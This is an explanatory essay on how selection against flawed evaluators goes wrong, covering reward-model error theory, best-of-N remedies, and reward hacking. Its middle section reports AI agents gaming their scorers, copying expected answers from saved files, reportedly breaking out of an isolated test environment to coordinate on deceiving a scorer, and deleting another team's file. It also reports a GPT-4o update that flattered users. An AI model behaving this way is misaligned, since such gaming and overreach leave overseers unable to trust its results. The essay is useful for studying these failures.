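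In the Cauchy case, selecting hard enough is no better than picking at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a worse case, in which the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scores if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

The usual training penalty for diverging from the original model also fails when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. Suppose a generator behaves normally except that once in 10,000 attempts it produces an output that scores a million. This adds 100 to its average score. With heavy-tailed errors, such outputs were already not especially rare, so making them slightly more common adds little to the penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that the score can rise without limit while the divergence shrinks towards zero and true value stays about where it started.

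Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of this in two real reward models. One model's scores for random strings of tokens were roughly normally distributed. The other's were roughly normal for text from a language model but ambiguous for random strings. They also searched for text with extreme scores. If a generator produced the best result 1% of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.02, at a divergence of about 13. But light-tailed scores don't guarantee light-tailed errors. The reassuring theorem also requires the errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that they are.

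It matters a great deal whether the judge's errors are independent of a poem's quality. Gui and colleagues show that if the judge is more erratic about bad poems than good ones, even normally distributed errors can make the winner worse than a random pick. The highest scores then go to bad poems that the judge greatly overrated. This might happen at a magazine if its judge had learned mostly from competent poems and scored gibberish unreliably.

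### Where the flaw is

In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Wahi uses an example with five possible outputs to show that it matters where a judge's scoring is flawed, as well as how far selection shifts the outputs. The table lists how often the generator produces each output, the output's true value, and the scores two flawed judges give it.

| Output | Frequency | True value | Judge A | Judge B |
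|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Judge A overrates two rare outputs, and Judge B overrates the most common one. Best-of-N with these numbers gives the following expected true values:

| Pool size (N) | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
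| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Judge A is useful until d and e begin to win, but Judge B does harm immediately. Limiting how far the output can diverge from the generator's ordinary behaviour helps with A but not with B. At N = 8, where Judge A does best, the divergence is about 1.1. With Judge B it can never exceed 0.69, because the candidate B scores highest already makes up half of what the generator writes, but a divergence of 0.69 is enough to reduce the true value to zero.

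Wahi also tried a more restricted way of shifting the output, as a rough stand-in for rewording a prompt. Under Judge A, this method ended with a true value of 0.60 because it couldn't concentrate entirely on e, but under Judge B it ended at 0.04. So a method that can make only limited changes is not necessarily safe. Bounds based on distance limit how much extra error optimisation can add, but they are often too loose to distinguish cases like these.

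### Selecting less greedily

If the trouble is at the top of the ranking, the magazine could, for example, print a poem chosen at random from the ten highest scorers. With the acrostic judge and 1,000 poems, on average one of those ten is an acrostic, and the printed poem's expected value is about 2.4. That is twice the top scorer's expected value, and slightly better than plain best-of-N with an ideal pool size. But with a perfect judge, the same policy would reduce the expected value from 3.24 to 2.64.

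Soft best-of-N does this more smoothly by choosing each candidate with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r}$, where $r$ is its proxy score. At $\lambda = 0$ every candidate is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N.

Khalaf and colleagues provide HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the best $\lambda$ or N. It uses a sample of candidates with both proxy scores and true values to look for the point where stronger selection stops increasing true value. In one test, the proxy was correct except among the top 5% of responses, where the researchers made true value fall as the score rose. With about 50 or more candidates, tuned soft selection achieved roughly 10% more true value than ordinary best-of-N.

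HedgeTune needs true values, at least for a one-off calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a stronger, more expensive model, but the result is only as good as that model. The procedure also relies on quality changing direction at most once, so it could settle on the wrong peak with a judge like the one in the percentile example. With Judge B, the best result it could give is not to select at all.

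### Distrusting unfamiliar candidates

Another approach is to discount high scores for candidates unlike those the reward model has learned to judge. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, provide the theory. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they show that best-of-N falls short of a good alternative by at most about

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

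where $C$ is larger when the generator rarely produces good answers, and $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's average squared error. Generating more candidates shrinks the first term but increases the second. An average error can be tiny because a severe mistake is rare, as with the acrostics, but the factor of N takes account of how often the search will run into it. They also prove that this second kind of loss really occurs in some cases, so it isn't just a weakness in their proof.

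InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to choosing the highest score, uses a first batch of candidates to calculate a cutoff score. It then goes through a second batch, rejecting candidates below the cutoff and accepting each of the others with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. A poem 2 points above the cutoff is therefore only twice as likely to be chosen as one 1 point above it, however large the batch is. This limits how often a rare, overrated poem can be chosen.

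The new method's guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. In a test on school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the new method's held up. But the cutoff depends on a caution setting, and the ideal setting depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon^2$, which the user usually doesn't know.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that method too conservative because it treats all unusual responses as equally suspect. They adjust individual scores instead. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical responses from the generator. If the network predicts these features badly for a new response, the response is probably unfamiliar, so they subtract a penalty from its score.

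They trained the network only on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on two harder sets as well. These are the accuracies with 512 candidates:

| How the winner was chosen | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

The penalty helped on all three question sets. But on the two harder ones, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar response gave the right answer more often than using the reward model. The method also has a mathematical guarantee, but only in a simplified setting with strong assumptions.

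Both methods depend on the reward model being reliable about typical candidates, so they are useless against Judge B. They would also be a questionable choice for a poetry magazine, because a daring poem may be as unfamiliar as one that fools the judge. The penalty would then push the magazine towards conventional verse, whether or not its editor wanted that.

### Using several judges

A second judge can greatly reduce the harm from rare flaws. Suppose the magazine adds another almost perfect judge, which overrates a different kind of poem, also one in 1,000, and uses the lower of the two scores. A poem now wins unfairly only if both judges overrate it. If their flaws are independent, this happens to one poem in a million, so the winner among 1,000 poems has an expected value of about 3.24, almost the same as with a perfect judge. The second judge doesn't help if both overrate the same kind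 of poem, such as acrostics.

Real judges fall in between. Eisenstein and others, whom Aouad and colleagues cite, found that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it. Wahi warns that repeated optimisation against the same panel can expose the biases its judges share, so their agreement is a poor test. A better test would be to check how many of the candidates that fool one judge also fool the others.

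### Checking the top of the ranking

Gui and colleagues propose testing the judge on the candidates it scores highest, because best-of-N picks from those. The test requires candidates whose true values are known. For each prompt, the user ranks the candidates by the judge's score and compares the average true value of the top-ranked ones with the overall average. If the top-ranked candidates are worse, the user caps N at the value that worked best in the sample, then tests that cap on separate data. The test depends only on the order of the judge's scores, not their size.

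On the public data, the caps raised accuracy by 0.85 percentage points across all 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points on the six with bad top scores. A form of soft selection did almost as well. Ordinary ranking accuracy was also almost as good a warning sign as a special test, which weakens the case for the test, at least for flaws common enough to appear among 32 responses.

This kind of check can't certify a pool larger than the one tested. If the magazine's editor reads 100 random poems, there is a 90% chance that none is an acrostic. But if the magazine generates 10,000 poems and the editor reads only the 20 with the highest scores, about half will be acrostics. The editor can therefore find rare flaws without reading many poems, provided the magazine selects from a larger pool during the test than it will in normal use.

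### Keeping an evaluator out of reach

The last safeguard is an evaluator that isn't used to choose the winner. It can show when true quality has peaked, which the proxy score alone can't.

Wahi distinguishes two kinds of independent test. Testing a system on new prompts with the same judge can reveal that it has memorised particular cases, but not that it exploits a general weakness in the judge. A different judge can reveal that weakness, but may miss problems that appear only on other prompts. The second judge also becomes less independent if the magazine keeps adjusting its prompt or pool size until that judge approves, because the magazine is then selecting on the second judge's score too. Wahi therefore recommends keeping a final set of tests untouched.

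For systems that keep training, Gao and colleagues discuss periodically collecting new human judgments and training a new reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, their formula implies that covering the same distance $d$ in $k$ rounds instead of one adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. The extra rounds correct errors that appear as the output moves away from the reward model's training data. They don't reduce the ordinary loss from noisy scores, and the benefit can't keep growing indefinitely as the rounds get shorter.

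Even fresh raters may share the judge's mistakes. If they spend only a few seconds on each poem, a clever acrostic may impress them too. The magazine wanted poems that readers would enjoy and remember, so a better check might be to ask subscribers a month later which poems they still recall.

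## How have search systems and AI agents exploited their evaluators?

The WINTER acrostics are invented, but engineers have found similar loopholes in their own evaluators since at least the 1990s. An exploit can arise by accident, when a blind search happens to find a loophole and keeps the result because it scores well. Training can also make an exploit habitual by repeatedly rewarding a flaw. Or a capable AI agent may recognise that something is scoring its work and try to satisfy the scorer instead of doing the task.

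At the magazine, an untrained generator might write an acrostic by chance, while one trained on the judge's scores might write one every time. An agent with access to the magazine's computers might open the file that stores the judge's scores. Because a blind search has no intentions to correct, the obvious remedy is a better evaluator. With agents, we can also ask why one exploits a loophole that another doesn't.

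### Blind search stumbles on a loophole

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures by repeatedly making altered copies of the candidates that score highest on a fitness function. In one, from 1994, Karl Sims wanted creatures made of simulated blocks to learn to move, so he scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. The highest scorers were tall, rigid towers that picked up speed by falling over.

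Other researchers had similar surprises:

| What they wanted | What they scored | What won |
|---|---|---|
| A creature that jumps | The greatest height of its centre of gravity | A tall tower that stood still |
| A repaired sorting program | Whether the numbers it returned were in order | A program that returned an empty list |
| Gentle braking for aircraft | The simulated force on the plane | A force too large for the computer to store, which it recorded as zero |
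| A better optical system | The formal specifications | A design with one lens over 20 metres thick |
| A network that learns which foods are poisonous | Correct choices about what to eat | A network that ignored the food, because food and poison always alternated |

These scores probably worked well for the candidates the researchers had in mind. Nobody had thought to rule out a 20-metre lens, because no optical engineer would propose one. Lehman and colleagues point out that fitness functions often leave out what experts take for granted.

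One of the stories shows that a program can behave differently during a test without any intelligence. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates rose anyway. The test always used the same inputs, and the surviving organisms stopped copying when they received them. They did this without any awareness of the test, because the procedure had deleted the fast copiers that didn't react this way.

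These stories show that exploitation is possible in many settings, but not how common it is. The researchers asked for anecdotes and chose 32 of the 90 submissions, and people whose fitness functions had worked as planned had nothing to send in.

Some newer systems use a language model instead of random mutation. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a model rewrites programs that search for mathematical objects, and an evaluator scores the objects they find. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on 67 problems, in which AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solutions to several. The paper also reports a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited faults in the set-up instead of finding genuine solutions.

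One such fault was checking a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, suppose a function must never be negative, but the evaluator checks only whole numbers. The function $x(x-1)$ would pass, even though it equals −0.25 at $x = 0.5$. Other exploits took advantage of unreliable answers from cheap language models used in the evaluation. Georgiev and colleagues don't say how often these exploits occurred. Selection for high scores is enough to explain them, whether or not the model recognised them as exploits, even though AlphaEvolve's variations aren't blind in Campbell's sense.

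A similar flaw undermined results that Sakana AI published in February 2025. Its AI CUDA Engineer combines language models with evolutionary search to write faster kernels, the small programs that do heavy arithmetic on Nvidia's graphics chips. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times. According to Import AI (2025), a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels noticed that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code. The flaw let some kernels avoid the check for correct answers, and a kernel can run much faster if it doesn't have to compute the right answer. Sakana AI, whose own testing had missed the flaw, confirmed it in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

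### Training makes a rewarded flaw habitual

Training a generator on a flawed score is worse than using that score in a search. Someone can discard a bad candidate that a search returns, but training can let the flaw affect everything the generator produces afterwards.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

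OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once. This update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal takes 2 points off a flattering answer and user approval adds 3. If approval makes up a share $w$ of the total reward, flattery earns

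$$-2(1-w) + 3w = 5w - 2.$$

When the signal that rewards flattery makes up 20% of the model's score, flattery lowers the score by 1 point. At 50%, flattery raises the score by half a point, and training will make it more common. Each signal still scores flattery as it did before, but someone has changed how much each one counts.

User approval is often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people rate an answer when they read it, before they see how following its advice turns out. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

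The checks before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but this test again relied on users' immediate reactions, so it was a poor check on a model trained to please them. The company's automatic evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones used to approve releases measured flattery. Some expert testers correctly sensed a problem, saying that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

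The evidence suggests, but doesn't prove, that the new user-approval signal caused the flattery. OpenAI describes its assessment as early, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. The company hasn't described an experiment that removed only the approval signal.

A system can pick up a rewarded habit even if nobody retrains the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes AI agents that reviewed contracts for a business. The agents flagged clauses that broke the rules and explained why, and a language-model judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. Another model repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to raise the agent's scores.

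One rewrite required the agent to begin every explanation with set phrases full of terms the judge rewarded. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects didn't change. The judge was passing explanations for their vocabulary rather than their reasoning. In another case, it rejected a sound explanation for lacking a standard phrase.

That agent did not improve at its job, and another got worse because of a data error. The error had labelled some faulty contracts as acceptable, including one without mandatory tax clauses. When the agent correctly reported that the clauses were missing, the judge marked it wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score.

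These are one engineer's observations, mostly from sets of fewer than 20 test cases, so they are weak evidence of how often such loops go wrong. Wahi's pass rates each come from a single run, though repeating a test without changes usually moved the result by at most one case. But the change from 23.1% to 80.0% would have looked like a great success to anyone who saw only the judge's verdicts.

### Capable agents go after the score

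An agent that can open files, run code and browse the web can raise its score in ways a poem generator can't. In Wahi's early tests, the agents' workspace contained saved results from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers. Agents found and copied from these files. One wrote in its reasoning that the file specified the expected answer and that it would output exactly that text. On 47 contract cases, runs that copied the answers scored 100%. With the files removed and no tools available, the same agent scored 68.1%.

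A mistake in the test exposed the cheating. The expected answer to one case called a harmless full stop a fatal violation. The agents passed that case too, although no honest reviewer would have given that answer.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

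*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports less dramatic examples from routine testing, with cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to CyberScoop, models searched the internet for solutions, probed the evaluation software and attacked unrelated systems. They also did not acknowledge that they were cheating. When a user challenged them, they called the rule-breaking wrong less than half the time.

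### How often do agents cheat?

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has gathered 3,607 unverified reports from users, and a language model classified 6.0% of them as reward hacking. That figure is a share of reports, so it doesn't measure how often agents exploit their evaluators. Nobody knows how many runs went well and were never reported.

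A rate requires someone to count the honest runs too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives 20 models the same 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which each one cheated. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
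|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts more than tampering with a scorer as cheating, so its rates cover more than evaluator exploitation. An agent also cheats if it reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or if it crosses a boundary it should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using. The rates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences near the top of the ranking mean little.

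Loopholes in the tests can't alone explain the difference between cheating rates of 0.8% and 62.8%, though, because the models faced the same scenarios. The most likely explanation is that the models have different dispositions, and some leave available shortcuts alone. Google's results show that models from the same developer differ too.

CyberScoop reports that in AISI's evaluations a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, although a strong agent may have no need to cheat and a weak one may never find the loophole. The researchers suspect that the differences between models come from training and alignment methods instead. A model might also behave well because it recognises a safety test, so it could cheat more often in ordinary work.

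This is a problem for the strong claim that values enter only through the selector, because the tests stay the same while the conduct changes with the generator. But the selector still matters even when the generator has a good disposition. Suppose a flawed evaluator always gives cheating runs the top score, and a user keeps the best of several independent runs. If the agent cheats 0.8% of the time, the user ends up with a cheating run about 8% of the time when choosing from ten runs and 55% of the time when choosing from 100. If the agent cheats 62.8% of the time, the user ends up with a cheating run 95% of the time when choosing from only three.

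The wording of the instructions also matters. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but 37.1% of those successes involved cheating, so they solved only 26.1% of tasks honestly.

Earlier audits found far less cheating, one in 0.3% of all logs and another in 3.4% of successful runs. The different denominators don't fully explain the gap, since successes through cheating made up about 15% of *all* of Kouremetis's ordinary runs. An audit's result probably depends a great deal on which models it covers, what they can access and how closely someone reads the logs.

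The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the warnings. The cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure.

### When does a tighter evaluator work?

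Many of the loopholes in the digital evolution stories had simple fixes. Sims let each creature settle before measuring its speed, so falling over no longer raised its score. The researchers testing whether networks could learn about poison put the food in random order. Ofria first varied the test inputs, but this only partly worked because organisms that copied faster some of the time could still pass the test. He succeeded by tracking copying rates along each organism's line of descent and removing any organism that would have copied faster than its ancestors.

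Other repairs only led to new exploits. After the motionless tower won the jumping contest, the researcher measured how high the creature's lowest block rose instead of the height of its centre of gravity. The new winner was a long pole with a heavy head that toppled over and flung its foot into the air. In another project, physicists looking for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms got a solution with every atom at the same point. They corrected their model to forbid this, but the next solution broke a different physical law, and they then ended the collaboration.

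The fixes that lasted seem to have made the exploit impossible or measured something much closer to the real goal. By contrast, the researcher in the jumping experiment replaced one rough proxy for jumping with another, and the physicists ruled out one impossible arrangement but left others. Telling an agent not to look for answers also leaves them within its reach, whereas Wahi's isolated environment removed them.

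Wahi draws a similar lesson from trying to improve a language-model judge that scored the quality of code. Four rounds of changes to its instructions, including stricter definitions and limits on scores, brought no clear improvement. Wahi then made the judge write its reasons before its score, instead of justifying a score it had already given. Exact agreement with the reference scores rose from 42.6% to 51.9%. Most of the reference scores came from a model calibrated against human experts, so the increase is only indirect evidence of agreement with people, and it doesn't show that the judge became harder to exploit.

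Wahi's system now also runs fixed checks that no language model can overrule. They address accidents like one in which an optimiser replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The software could then no longer read the judge's replies, so it recorded a score of 3 out of 5 for everything without reporting an error. Those scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ones had been, so the system selected the empty rubric as an improvement. Wahi counts 13 rejected or reversed changes in roughly 50 rounds of optimisation, including this one, which only a human audit caught.

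Developers of kernel benchmarks have also tightened their tests. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists common tricks, such as writing the required code but never running it, and describes stricter tests made in response. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* presents a new benchmark from Sakana AI as a remedy for loopholes in existing ones. The benchmark tests kernels under more varied conditions, so a program that works only in one special case is less likely to pass.

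In mathematics, a second, stricter evaluator can check the selected candidate. When AlphaEvolve produced a promising general construction, Georgiev and colleagues sometimes had another AI system derive a formula for its size, then compared the formula with sizes they had computed. Once, they also obtained a formal proof that a computer could check. Formal verification was possible only for fairly simple proofs, and they had to check harder ones by hand.

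The magazine can't get a formal proof that a poem is good, but it can copy the accident that exposed Wahi's agents by planting a few poems its editor knows are bad, including some with odd features such as acrostics. If one ranks near the top, the editor should stop trusting the ranking until someone finds out why.

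## How much of the values stays in the generator?

Even a selector that nobody could fool would choose only among the poems the generator writes. Critics of the strong claim that values enter only through the selector start from this limit.

### What the pool leaves out

If the generator writes a funny winter poem once in a million attempts, only about one in every thousand pools of 1,000 will contain one. A magazine that prints one poem a week, each chosen from a new pool of 1,000, would wait about 19 years on average for its first funny one. It would need about 693,000 candidates for an even chance of finding one this week, and about 3 million for a 95% chance. A better judge doesn't change these numbers. But if developers retrained the generator to write a funny poem once in a hundred attempts, a pool of 1,000 would contain about ten.

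The same conclusion follows from divergence, which measures how far selection moves the output. Printing a funny poem every time would require a divergence of at least $\ln(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 13.8$, but best-of-1,000 can produce at most 5.91.

Probabilities this small occur in practice, even for trivial choices. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that models asked to pick one of several options with equal probability gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. In some cases the top option scored more than 14 higher than another on the natural-log scale on which models score possible next words, so the lower-scoring option would turn up less than once in a million draws. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, from 1 to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one against it. The paper attributes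 the problem to the training that teaches models to follow instructions.

The magazine can easily solve this by asking for a funny poem. But then its preference for humour enters through the prompt, before selection begins, and only if someone thinks to include it.

### Leanings that reward models inherit

Developers usually build a reward model by adapting a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether reward models keep the language model's leanings. They took ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, and asked 54 variations of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", with half asking about the worst thing instead. They used each model to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a possible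 answer. They compared the ranks of words that psychologists had sorted into *agency* (such as "freedom" and "success") and *communion* (such as "love" and "family").

Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever. The difference was medium-sized, and both families ranked communion words highly. The ten answers that Gemma-based models scored highest included, on average, five communion words and no agency words. For Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

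These reward models came from various developers, so their preference data might have explained the difference. Christian and colleagues therefore trained their own, using the same comparisons and settings for a small Llama model and a small Gemma model. The gap narrowed early in training, then stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Across runs with different amounts of data, mostly removing the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Even 100,000 didn't close the gap between either model and a third family, Qwen. The language models showed the same split between agency and communion before they were trained as reward models.

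One-word answers are a narrow test, and a reward model that slightly prefers "freedom" to "love" might still rank whole poems sensibly. The controlled training runs used only small models, but they show that two magazines could collect the same votes from the same readers and still end up with scorers that have different values.

These leanings still act through the selector, as a defender of the strong claim could point out. But they came from the text that Meta or Google used for pretraining, not from the readers whose votes trained the selector, and probably no one intended this.

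### An agent that wants a high grade

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, raised a different objection in 2022. Turner considers an AI agent that proposes plans and a grader that rates them, and argues that the agent's goal should not be to get high grades. Suppose people want diamonds, and the grader estimates how many diamonds a plan will produce. If the agent's only goal is a high estimate, the plan that best meets it may be one that tricks the grader into returning an absurdly large number, so the agent has a reason to look for the grader's mistakes.

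Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. In one version the boy comes to care about working hard, and in the other he comes to care about doing whatever his mother would rate as hard work. At first the two boys behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, so she overrates anything that happens near the gym, and as the second boy gets cleverer he spends more and more time there. Eventually he looks for an argument so persuasive that she would give full marks to anything. The first boy has no use for such an argument, because it wouldn't help him work hard.

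As in best-of-N, the more plans an agent considers, the more the top grade is due to error. But Turner's agent deliberately searches for the grader's flaws, while a poem generator samples without aiming at its judge's flaws. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an agent as intelligent as the grader. The argument doesn't apply to using grades during training, or to a person who thinks of five plans and picks the one that sounds best.

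Critics reply that trainers can also instil the wrong values. If a trainer once mistakes a picture of diamonds for real ones and rewards the agent for it, the agent may come to care about pictures of diamonds, and a capable agent will fill the world with them. For the trainer, this is as bad as the agent fooling a grader. Turner answers that somewhat wrong values need not lead to disaster. Someone who loves pink diamonds and someone who loves white ones will both make diamonds, whereas a grader has to be right about every plan the agent might find. This seems correct for small errors, but valuing pictures of diamonds instead of real ones isn't a small error.

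Critics also think Turner has in mind a simple, fixed grader that evaluates only the finished plan. A better grader could read the agent's reasoning, reject plans that look suspicious and become more capable as the agent does. It would be harder to fool, but the agent would still have an incentive to fool it, and Turner would rather not create that conflict.

Turner seems right about the incentive, which is a reason to want good values in the generator itself. An editor would rather commission a poet who cares about poems than one who cares only about being accepted. But the critics are right that someone has to judge an agent's behaviour while training it to care about the right things. Values in a generator may therefore depend on an earlier selector having worked correctly.

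### Training on what people picked

Best-of-N leaves the generator unchanged, but developers can train the next generator on the selected outputs. This already happens with images. Midjourney gives users four pictures for each request, and they can ask for a larger version of a favourite. The public dataset JourneyDB consists of pictures that users chose this way, and anyone can train a new model on it.

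Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if this goes on for many rounds. In their model, people see $K$ outputs at a time and pick one, with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ measures how much they like it. The next generator learns to reproduce the distribution of picks exactly, and the process repeats. When $K$ is large, the probability of an output $x$ after $t$ rounds is

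$$p_t(x) \propto p_0(x)\, e^{t\,r(x)},$$

where $p_0$ is the original generator. This is the formula for reinforcement learning from human feedback with the penalty setting $\tau$ equal to $1/t$. Ten rounds of people picking favourites therefore have the same effect as deliberate training with $\tau = 0.1$, although nobody has fitted a reward model or set out to optimise anything.

Take the readers who preferred a melancholy poem to a funny one by 60 to 40, and a generator that starts out writing equal numbers of each. The share of melancholy poems grows as follows:

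| Rounds of retraining | Readers pick from two | Readers pick from very many |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 60% |
| 5 | 74% | 88% |
| 10 | 89% | 98% |
| 20 | 99% | over 99.9% |

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the process ends with the original generator restricted to the outputs people rate highest. Anything rated even slightly lower disappears. But even unlimited selection preserves the original generator's preferences among outputs tied for the top rating. If poems about rain and poems about frost are tied, and the first generator wrote three about rain for every one about frost, the final generator will do the same.

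Repeated rounds of selection can't create an output that the first generator could never produce, but they can make rare outputs common, which a single round of best-of-N can't. One round with $K$ candidates makes an output at most $K$ times as likely. With four candidates at a time, a poem that starts at one in a million would need at least ten rounds to become the usual result, and some early round would have to include enough poems for it to appear.

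The researchers tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as planes and frogs. In each of ten rounds, their model generated 50,000 pictures, and a simulated chooser picked 2,500 of them for retraining. When the chooser favored planes, the model ended up producing almost nothing else. When the chooser instead favored pictures that a classifier could label confidently, whatever their category, the categories still became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others.

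Adding real photographs to each round's training data kept the categories roughly balanced, and the average rating still rose. But *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a small amount of real data couldn't counteract people who deliberately picked bad outputs.

All this assumes that people's tastes stay the same, but readers who see nothing except melancholy poems may come to prefer them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lets tastes drift towards whatever the model produces. Without outside data, any single kind of output can then take over for good, provided it starts far enough ahead in both the model's output and people's taste. That output may win because of its early lead, whereas with fixed tastes readers at least get what they liked best to begin with. If a large enough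 share of each round's training data comes from a fixed outside collection, the system settles in the same state wherever it started. Values then also enter through the choice of that collection.

### Raters who like the familiar

Even one round of training can narrow the range of a generator's outputs if the people comparing them prefer familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested for this preference using 6,874 pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and people had rated them equally correct. They measured how predictable each response was to a language model trained only on ordinary text. People tended to rate the more predictable response as more helpful overall.

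The researchers treat the reward as true quality plus a bonus for familiarity,

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log p_0(y),$$

where $p_0(y)$ is the original model's probability of writing $y$. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.57 with one language model as the measure of predictability and 0.65 with another. Putting this reward into the usual training formula gives

$$p(y) \propto p_0(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\tau}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\tau}.$$

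If $\alpha$ is positive, then $\gamma$ is greater than 1 and training amplifies the model's existing tendencies. Suppose the original model is four times as likely to open a winter poem with falling snow as with a bus stop, and the two poems are equally good. With $\gamma = 3$, the trained model is 64 times as likely to open with snow as with the bus stop. In creative writing, many answers are often equally good, and familiarity then determines which ones the trained model is most likely to produce.

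By this account, the raters cause the loss of variety, so even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would reproduce it. This might also help explain why so many models compare time to a river. However, predictable text is often easier to follow, and clearer answers are more helpful. The test controlled only for correctness, so $\alpha$ may partly measure quality.

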